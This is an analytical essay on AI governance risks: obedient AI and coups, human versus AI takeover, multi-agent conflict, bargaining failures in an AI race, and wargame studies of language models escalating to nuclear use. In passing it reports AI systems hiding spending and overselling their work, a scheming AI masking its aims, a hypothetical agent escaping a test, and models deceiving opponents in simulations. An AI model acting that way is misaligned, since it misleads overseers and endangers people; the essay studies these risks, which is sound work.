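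Democracies maintain institutions with enough force to overthrow them. Nielsen notes that the United States has never had a military coup, despite the power of its Department of Defense, and suggests that understanding why might help with governing AI. The absence of a coup is evidence against the idea that anyone who commands overwhelming force will use it to rule.

The example is favourable, since Singh's data show that coup attempts have been common elsewhere. Even where armies stay loyal to civilian governments, soldiers can refuse orders, whereas an obedient AI would do what its operator told it to. Soldiers' pay also comes from an economy that prolonged repression would damage, and a president cannot use nuclear weapons to make people go to work.

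An AI force trained only to obey would not refuse an order to seize power, and other AI systems could keep the economy running without human workers. The comparison with armies would hold only if designers gave the AI something like a soldier's ability to refuse, as law-following AI would have, or left enough people in the chain of command. Making the force more obedient to a single commander would make it less like the armies that have not overthrown democracies.

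### Rule by a person or by a misaligned AI

If obedient AI makes AI takeover less likely and human takeover more likely, it matters which would be worse. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse, though he calls his essay a rough research note.

Davidson first compares an average AI with an average person. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can watch it much more closely than anyone can watch a person. Davidson found the models of early 2025 kinder and more patient than most people, and he expects future models to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

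But a person or AI that seizes the world would not be average. If an AI takes over, its training has evidently failed in some important respect. People also know much less about the range of values an AI might have than about the range of human values, so the worst cases could be further from anything they would want. Davidson thinks this makes AI takeover look considerably worse than comparing an average person with an average AI suggests. He adds that the failure might be limited, because the AI could have stopped accepting human authority while keeping fairly decent aims for the future.

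A human usurper is also likely to be worse than the average person. People willing to seize absolute power are more likely to be callous or manipulative, and they may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also make enormous mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid, although the ruler could take an AI's advice. But a ruler with no rivals and almost unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

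Davidson acknowledges a serious weakness in his case, which is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting the job done, with much less training in kindness. Such an AI could use most of the future for something of no value to people. Later evidence also weakens his starting point. OpenAI's research agent hid its spending, and Redwood describes models that oversell their work and so are less honest than the ones he praises. In any case, good manners in conversation are weak evidence of what an AI would do with absolute power, since a scheming AI would have them too.

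The comparison also depends on values, because the two outcomes could be bad in different ways. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about which is worse. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and an empty one is worth zero. Suppose also that a human dictator has a 95 percent chance of producing a future worth 20 and a 5 percent chance of producing one full of deliberate cruelty, while a misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of producing a future worth 50 and otherwise leaves nothing of value. The AI's average is 10. The dictator's average is 14 if the cruel future is worth −100, which makes human rule better, but only 4 if it is worth −300, which makes AI rule better.

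Someone who cares most about people now alive might prefer a human dictator to an AI takeover, because the dictator would probably spare at least some of them, while an AI might spare nobody. Someone who thinks human self-government has value in itself may see little difference, since nearly everyone loses it either way. If an AI's happiness also counts, a world without people might still contain something good. Davidson mostly judges outcomes by human moral standards, and he acknowledges that the standards developers train into AI are largely liberal and Western.

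Even if Davidson is right, obedient AI could be worth having. If human takeover is one and a half times as bad as AI takeover, lowering the chance of AI takeover by 10 percentage points is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of human takeover by less than about 6.7 points. His view makes it more important to restrain the people in charge of AI as well as the AI itself. It supports leaving AI uncontrolled only if control raises the chance of human takeover by nearly as much as it lowers the chance of AI takeover, or if human takeover is far worse.

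## Conflict between AI systems that obey different owners

Restraining the people in charge of each AI would not remove the risks that arise between owners. Suppose two rival states each have near-human AI that does exactly what its government wants, and neither government is planning a coup or wants a war. The two systems could still bring disaster on both countries, because each works for one side and nobody is responsible for the combined result.

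*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that aligning each AI with a different person or state does not prevent conflict if those people or states want different things. The paper defines "conflict" broadly, as any case in which parties with partly overlapping interests miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Most wars fit this definition, as does overfishing by competing boats.

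### Good service that adds up to a bad result

A mild example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves that user well, but if everyone's assistant does it, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use.

Language models have done badly at a more formal version of this problem. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of AI agents managed a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54 percent of cases. When one agent takes too much, the others often take more too. The models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but overfishing comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill, since each agent gains by taking more whatever the others do.

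Systems that share a goal can also fail to coordinate. Hammond's team trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Each model followed its own rule, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Better communication should solve many such problems. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict, because more capable agents may pursue their owners' opposing interests more effectively.

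The harms in these examples are small and reversible. Conflict would become an existential catastrophe if it caused a war from which civilisation never recovered or gave the winner permanent rule. It could also contribute to one by pushing rivals to build AI that nobody can control.

### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

War is wasteful, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they sometimes fail because each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or because one side may not trust the other to keep the deal later.

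Suppose states A and B both claim territory worth 100. A war would do 15 worth of damage to each of them, and A would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A on average, so A accepts any peaceful share of 45 or more. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B on average, so B accepts any split that leaves A with at most 75. Both prefer any split between those limits to war. The range is 30 wide because peace avoids a combined 30 in damage.

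Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. A demands at least 65 and B at least 45, for a total of 110, so no deal can satisfy both. At least one of them must be wrong, since their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1. If A's estimate of its own chance is *a* and B's is *b*, a deal is possible only when (*a* + *b* − 1) × 100 is no more than their combined losses from war. Here the left side is 40 and the losses are 30. If their estimates had been 0.7 and 0.5, the left side would have been 20, and they could have settled despite their disagreement.

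The two governments can't simply share what they know. A may be confident because its AI has found a flaw in B's air defences, but if A proves this, B will repair the flaw. If A only claims to have a secret advantage, B has little reason to believe it, because A would say the same thing if it were bluffing.

AI is likely to widen disagreements between rivals about their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already crippled its forces. Because AI progresses rapidly, even an accurate estimate of a rival's strength could be badly out of date within months.

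Good AI advisers might correct some of this overconfidence. An honest system could tell A's leaders that their real chance is 0.6, and if B's advisers agreed, a deal would be possible again. But each adviser would mostly see its own side's secrets, so both could give careful estimates and still disagree.

AI could also leave less room for a deal by reducing what governments lose when they start a war. If robots replaced most soldiers and each side's losses fell from 15 to 5, A would insist on at least 55 and B would let it have at most 65. A combined overconfidence of just over 10 points would be enough to prevent a settlement. If each side would lose 60 in a nuclear war, however, fighting would be worth 0 to A and −20 to B, so both would accept any split. Deliberate war between nuclear powers therefore becomes likely in this model only if leaders think AI would let them win with much smaller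 losses, and they could be disastrously wrong.

### Promises that a stronger rival could break

War can happen even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. They agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.2 because B's AI is improving faster. B could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from a war, so A would get at most 35 in any later settlement. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A, so A attacks.

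Both would do better than they would by fighting if B let A keep 50 permanently. B would have 50 instead of the 25 it expects from war today, and A would have 50 instead of 45. But once B is stronger it can get at least 65, so A has good reason to doubt a promise to settle for 50. This is a commitment problem: a deal would benefit both sides, but neither can trust the other to keep it. In this example it leads to war whenever A expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 30 points, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

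B could also compensate A in advance with something B cannot take back. If A trusted B to leave it 35 later, a payment worth slightly more than 10 would be enough. If A feared the worst, it would expect only 5 later, because fighting would then be worth 0.2 × 100 − 15. It would therefore want slightly more than 40 now. B would still do better than by fighting, since it would keep 95 of the territory's value and have about 55 left after the payment, far more than the 25 it expects from war.

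Hammond and colleagues mention an older example, the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power contributed greatly to the First World War. Russia might have prevented the war by committing not to expand its influence, but it had no way to make that commitment credible.

The risk of war depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. If A's chance fell by 40 points over twenty years, B could compensate A gradually, and A would have time to recover or find allies. If automated research caused the same fall in six months, the two governments might not have time to agree on compensation. Secrecy can make war less likely or more likely. A cannot launch a preventive war over a breakthrough it knows nothing about, but it may attack because of a rumoured breakthrough that never happened.

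### A race that both sides could lose

Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence between the United States and China. Either country could lose the race, or the race could start a war. Humanity could also lose control of AI, which was not a risk in earlier arms races.

They see several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make the two countries' existing dispute over Taiwan's status more dangerous, because much of the world's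 supply of advanced chips comes from there.

Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence, so that the rival could no longer retaliate. Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to launch in a crisis.

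The risk that a race leads to loss of control matters most for judging the value of controlling near-human AI. Rivals in a hurry would spend less time on alignment, share less safety research and keep more of their work secret. Suppose a government thinks losing the race would be half as bad as extinction, and expects a 40 percent chance of losing if it slows down. If racing would guarantee victory as long as the AI stayed under control, the government would accept up to a 20 percent chance of extinction to win. If two rivals each built a superintelligence and independently ran a 20 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one lost control would be 36 percent. Successful control of today's systems might make governments more willing to take this risk, because the next step would look manageable.

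Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would let this happen without starting a preventive war. In the example above, such a lead is the kind of shift that would give China a reason to attack early. The lead would also help only if the leading government chose to use it to work on safety.

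Rendall and colleagues do not think a full race has begun. China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and they take the repeated loosening of American chip export controls as a sign that the US has not consistently been racing either. The evidence about the US weakened on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

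### Whether obedient AI rewards the first attacker

The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in 2024 that solving alignment could lead to a conflict among many owners of powerful AI, which would be more complicated than one between two governments. He expects the first generally capable AIs to take orders, partly because this seems easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge like power.

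Whoever controls the first human-level AI could try to stop everyone else from building one, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act. Herd thinks this probably won't happen. If progress is fairly gradual, the first AI will be too weak to do this easily, so its owners would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. They might not dare to try, and the attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war.

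AI that can improve itself would then spread to more and more owners. Herd fears that one owner will eventually order an AI to hide, build up its strength and take over. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. Each owner would prefer that nobody attacked, but each knows that whoever attacks first will probably win.

The risk of conflict depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner had an independent 1 percent chance per year of attacking, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 9 percent with nine owners and 63 percent with a hundred. A reader objected that the risk may not grow this way, because the other owners have a reason to unite against an aggressor. On this view, each new owner adds a possible attacker but also makes the existing owners more cautious. Deterrence has held so far, although nine countries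 now have nuclear weapons.

Another reader saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins, the first owner could carry out a pivotal act, but if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker cannot stop others from building AI that later displaces it. One reply was that an attack could be possible but so bloody that responsible owners put it off, leaving the worst owner to strike first. This resolves the contradiction but still depends on attack having a large advantage over defence.

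A third reader doubted that it does. This reader thought biotechnology was the clearest case where attack is easier, and other fields much less so. The example of the two states shows how large the advantage has to be to prevent agreement. Suppose striking first adds 20 points to either side's chance of winning. The side that struck first would then win with probability 0.8 if it were A and 0.6 if it were B. Their demands would be 65 and 45, as in the case of overconfidence, and no peaceful split would satisfy both, even though both would judge their chances correctly. If striking first added only 10 points, they would demand 55 and 35 and could still agree. Herd's conclusion therefore depends on surprise being worth more than war costs, and nobody knows whether that will be true of advanced AI.

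In conclusions added after the discussion, Herd wrote that he had found none of the suggested solutions workable. He thought humanity could survive for some time as long as only a few governments controlled superintelligence, but not indefinitely unless those systems invented ways to cooperate that no human has yet thought of. He hoped that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits to win other countries' support. This is a considerable retreat from the idea that the first attacker wins, because the outcome would depend on political choices made while few people had the technology.

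### Asking safe systems to keep the peace

In 2023, Andrew Critch estimated about a 50 percent chance that interactions among AI systems would cause human extinction some years after developers had individually "safe" general AI running. His later estimate for humanity gradually ceding control to AI was also about 50 percent. Adding the two together would be a mistake, because both concern what happens among AI systems and institutions even if developers solve each system's problems separately.

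People with safe AI could ask it to solve the bargaining problem for them. The person who suggested this to Critch also saw that it might fail, because bargaining is partly a philosophical problem in which the parties may disagree about what would be fair, and a safe AI could still be bad at philosophy.

AI could help by searching a huge number of possible settlements, monitoring whether both sides keep an agreement, or acting as a mediator. If A and B have overlooked a split that both would accept, a clever mediator can find it. But when A demands 65 and B demands 45, no such split exists. Hammond and colleagues argue that bargaining failures of this kind come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them by default. If an AI adviser's job is to serve A, it could explain the commitment problem perfectly and still recommend attacking.

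Critch could not say how humanity would avoid the outcome. His best guess, which he called "not an optimistic one", was a worldwide set of rules or norms that would limit the use of computing power while leaving people free to think and use AI but unable to destroy civilisation. His 50 percent estimate is a personal judgement, and it would be too high if a few governments kept control of the most dangerous systems and reached stable agreements. His argument does not depend on that number, because making each system safe does not determine how the systems' owners will treat one another.

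### Inspections, binding promises and joint ownership

Verification could prevent a war caused by overconfidence without making the two sides agree completely. In the example, it would have to reduce their combined overconfidence from 40 points to 30. Inspectors could perhaps do this by measuring each side's computing power, even if they learned little about what its AI can do.

An inspection may reveal the secrets that make a state strong. An AI inspector might avoid this problem. It could in principle check a data centre, report only whether the centre followed the rules and erase everything else, which a human inspector cannot do. Hammond and colleagues also discuss cryptographic methods for proving, without disclosing all the data, that somebody ran a particular program. Both governments would still have to trust the inspecting system, and each would suspect one that the other had built.

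Verification also becomes harder as AI becomes cheaper to build. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relies on counting large data centres might therefore provide safety for years, but not permanently.

Credible commitments address the other cause of war in Fearon's account. A state makes one by binding itself so that it cannot break its word, or would lose a great deal by doing so. AI might make this easier because it runs as code. In theory, two programs that can read each other's code could each cooperate only after confirming that the other will. No one has put this to practical use yet, and reading a modern AI model's weights does not reveal how the model will behave.

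The same power to commit can make conflict worse. Suppose A programs its forces to attack unless it gets at least 70% of what is in dispute, and B programs its own to attack unless it gets at least 40%. Either demand alone would leave the other side with a share it prefers to war. But the two demands add up to 110%, so the machines would fight even though their owners would rather settle. Each side has an incentive to commit first, which could start a race to issue threats.

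The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was an early commitment of this kind. It was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an enemy had killed the country's leaders, which was valuable as a deterrent but would have left little chance to correct a false alarm. Keeping a person involved reduces this risk but does not remove it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to overrule the system and chose to trust it.

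Joint ownership would address the cause of the commitment problem. If A and B shared an advanced AI on equal terms, progress would no longer lower A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Those plans failed, and similar obstacles remain. The country that hosted the computers could seize them, so the owners might have to place essential parts in several countries and require every owner's approval for major uses. A single project would also concentrate power among the people who ran it, which could make an AI-enabled coup easier.

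Sharing safety research requires much less of governments. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state likewise has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But such solutions might also make the rival's AI more useful for war, so governments would probably be most willing to share methods that prevent accidents without improving performance.

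### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to cooperate on AI accidents. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), does not use that name but also gives November for the next round.

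US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China plan to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel could help when an AI causes damage that looks like an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But Washington could send one only if the company had reported the problem. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* say that each government must first require major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and that the two must then agree on which incidents to pass on. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly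 who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even a well-run channel would do little about the commitment problem. Governments could use it to show that an intrusion was an accident, but the United States could not use it to assure China that it would still respect Chinese interests in five years if it had much better AI. The channel also would not slow the competition that creates this fear. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He notes that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

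President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted AI regulation, although he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Public accounts of the trip do not show whether the dialogue held its November round.

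The agreement on military AI addresses a real danger, since language models have often escalated in simulated crises. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. A person who approves every strike within seconds would satisfy the agreement as Bessent describes it. Without a definition or inspections, neither country can show the other that its people do more than that.

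## What simulated crises show about AI and escalation

The danger of commanders deferring to a machine depends partly on what the machine tends to recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models run invented nations in wargames and found that most of the models escalated, with sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that some models entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

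### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike.

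On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (the intention it declared) and an action. The two did not have to match, so Payne could measure how often a model did what it said it would. Neither side saw the other's choices until both had committed. The ladder of actions had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option on a scale from −95 to 1,000, with the first nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

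The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents. Once a model chose any nuclear option, even a verbal warning, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing its choice with an option one to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

At least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached the level at which a state threatens to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. After a nuclear warning, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

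The 95 percent figure counts games, not moves. In *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic on the forum LessWrong points out that no model crossed the threshold in more than 11 percent of its actions. The two figures are compatible, because if each side independently crossed it on 10 percent of its turns, at least one would cross it in about 96 percent of 15-turn games. Any option above 450 on the scale counts as crossing the threshold, including two that are threats, so actual strikes may have been somewhat less common than the 95 percent figure suggests.

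| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it crossed the nuclear-use threshold | Actions that matched its signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In the nine games without a deadline, which could run for up to 40 turns, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost to every rival. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of one game, it wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

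The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, defeat would destroy the losing player's government, and in another, whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

Claude usually did what it said when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation its actions exceeded its signals in 60 to 70 percent of cases. It often threatened cities but never chose all-out war. Gemini was erratic and the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did on the fourth turn of one game after a warning of an imminent attack. Even when GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that he was surprised by how easily the models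 grasped the value of deception. The models were misleading an opponent rather than their own overseers, so this was not scheming, and control would not have targeted it.

The outcome also depended on which models played each other. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played itself, one side had used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two governments with restrained systems might therefore keep the peace. But a government choosing its system by the results of the open-ended games would have picked Claude over GPT-5.2, and its rival would have had the same reason to.

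### Whether the rules produced the escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded aggression. A model that made a concession while its opponent pressed forward automatically lost territory, and deaths did not affect the score. Under the rules, mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so one side could attack the other's cities and still win. The newsletter post *Trigger-Happy AI?* argues that the models were simply following the rules of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It also notes that Claude Sonnet 4 was older than the models it faced.

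The accidents could only escalate the crisis, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, although some of Payne's footnotes describe all-out war as its own choice. The LessWrong critic concludes that GPT-5.2 was unlucky and Claude lucky. This has some merit, because Claude reached the level of threatening cities ten times, and an accident of two or more steps from there would have meant all-out war. If each of those ten choices carried a 10 percent risk of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, Claude had only about an even chance of avoiding all-out war.

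But accidents do not explain why GPT-5.2 had already chosen a campaign of several nuclear strikes in one of those games and a final warning before an all-out attack in the other. Better scoring rules would not remove the problem for governments either. A leader might well tell an AI to hold a piece of territory at all costs, and that instruction would leave out the same things as Payne's score. An AI could then escalate because it followed the instruction faithfully.

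Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, is that models learn from what people have written about nuclear strategy. The classic texts cover threats and resolve at length, but people have written much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts mostly stay out of the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but unproven. They call Payne's work thoughtful, but warn against treating games between models as evidence of how people would behave.

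The way a researcher presents a decision can also determine whether a model answers at all. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models he tested took part when he presented the same decision as a move in a board game. Only one side in his game had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the winning move, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often models would recommend a strike in a real crisis. It does suggest that a model that refuses a request may comply when the wording changes. Some of the models also recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

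### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. The others were about whether to join arms control agreements, build nuclear weapons or intervene against another country's nuclear programme. In one escalation scenario, a rival's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model has to advise the government. It can recommend that the government not escalate, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force.

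The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. They put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for 380,560 responses in total. The prompts had no correct answers. The main escalation score was the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with every scenario counting equally.

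This share ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, from Zhipu AI. Almost all of these responses were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40 percent of the time and avoided escalation 20 percent of the time. All eight models chose nuclear options less often than that and avoided escalation more often.

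The same model could give very different advice when asked again. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A more consistent model was not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

People may keep asking a model the same question until they like the answer. If the model has a 20 percent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time, an official who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The official could then give it to a president as the machine's advice. Recording every answer would help, as long as someone other than that official read the record.

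Changing the wording had a smaller effect than changing the country the model advised. In one version, Jensen's team added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the nuclear share from 16 to 24 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 percentage points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no statistically reliable difference for the other five models. Averaged over all eight, the nuclear share was 10 percent when the model advised the United States and 31 percent when it advised North Korea. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias.

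Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 0.01 percent of its escalation responses, but in Payne's games with deadlines, it crossed the nuclear-use threshold every time. A model has more chances to cross the threshold in a game than in a single question, but that cannot explain so large a gap. A single restrained answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave over a long crisis that it was losing.

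### Comparisons with people

Neither study included human players, so neither can show whether people would have been more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2024 or earlier with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that they shift when the scenario changes.

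Human players do not face real nuclear war either, but they bring professional habits and know that colleagues will judge them. Payne suggests that the models may be willing to use nuclear weapons because they lack fear. He also considers the possibility that human restraint looks stronger than it is because no crisis since 1945 has put enough pressure on it. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

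Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions by drafting the options that leaders see. Jensen's team point to the growing use of language models in defence, and cite a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. A model that included a nuclear threat in one in ten briefings could make such threats seem more ordinary, even if it never recommended a strike.

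### Whether AI could calm a crisis

One of Payne's games shows how one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back. Claude received a warning that Gemini was about to launch a nuclear attack, but it noted that the intelligence might be wrong and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini de-escalated in response. The game's scoring gave Claude a reason to exploit this, and Claude then built up its advantage step by step and won.

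Models might also bargain more if researchers gave them more options. Jensen's group repeated a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" added as an option. In the arms control questions, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed cooperation with conditions attached. This is far from negotiating a treaty, but it shows that a fixed list of options can hide compromises that models would otherwise propose.

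Neither study asked a model to mediate between two sides. The LessWrong critic proposes an AI run by a third party that could advise against a nuclear escalation or veto it but never start one. As an adviser, it might catch a misreading that leaders under pressure had missed. A veto would be much harder to agree on, because it would require even more trust than an AI inspector. Panda and Reddie more modestly suggest that strategists write more about how to end wars and tolerate defeat, partly because future models will learn from that writing.

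### A more direct experiment

Jensen and colleagues recommend asking experts to respond to the same scenarios and studying how people and models work together over several turns. They also recommend testing the exact systems that government agencies plan to use, with the same instructions and documents. These studies would show more about AI advice, but when AI systems with different owners come into conflict, the owners also have something to lose.

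Researchers could create such principals with real money. Suppose two people have an hour to divide $100. If either breaks off the talks, they lose $30 between them and a weighted lottery decides who gets the remaining $70. Each has private information about the odds, which is a standard reason that bargaining fails. In the first group, pairs negotiate alone. In the second, each person has an AI adviser. In the third, each person's AI negotiates for them, and in the fourth, both people share an AI mediator. The main result would be how often pairs in each group end up in the lottery.

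The experimenters could also vary the instructions. If systems told to "win" broke off talks much more often than systems told to protect their owner's earnings, the danger would come largely from what owners ask for. If both groups broke off talks equally often, better instructions would not be enough. The experimenters could also make one person's odds worsen over time, to test whether a mediator could arrange a deal before that person gives up on the talks.

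Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Payne's. Researchers would need about 290 pairs in each of the four groups, nearly 1,200 in total, to detect reliably that a mediator had cut the failure rate from 30 to 20 percent. They could then run a smaller version with military officers and diplomats to see whether people with professional experience of crises overrule bad advice more often.
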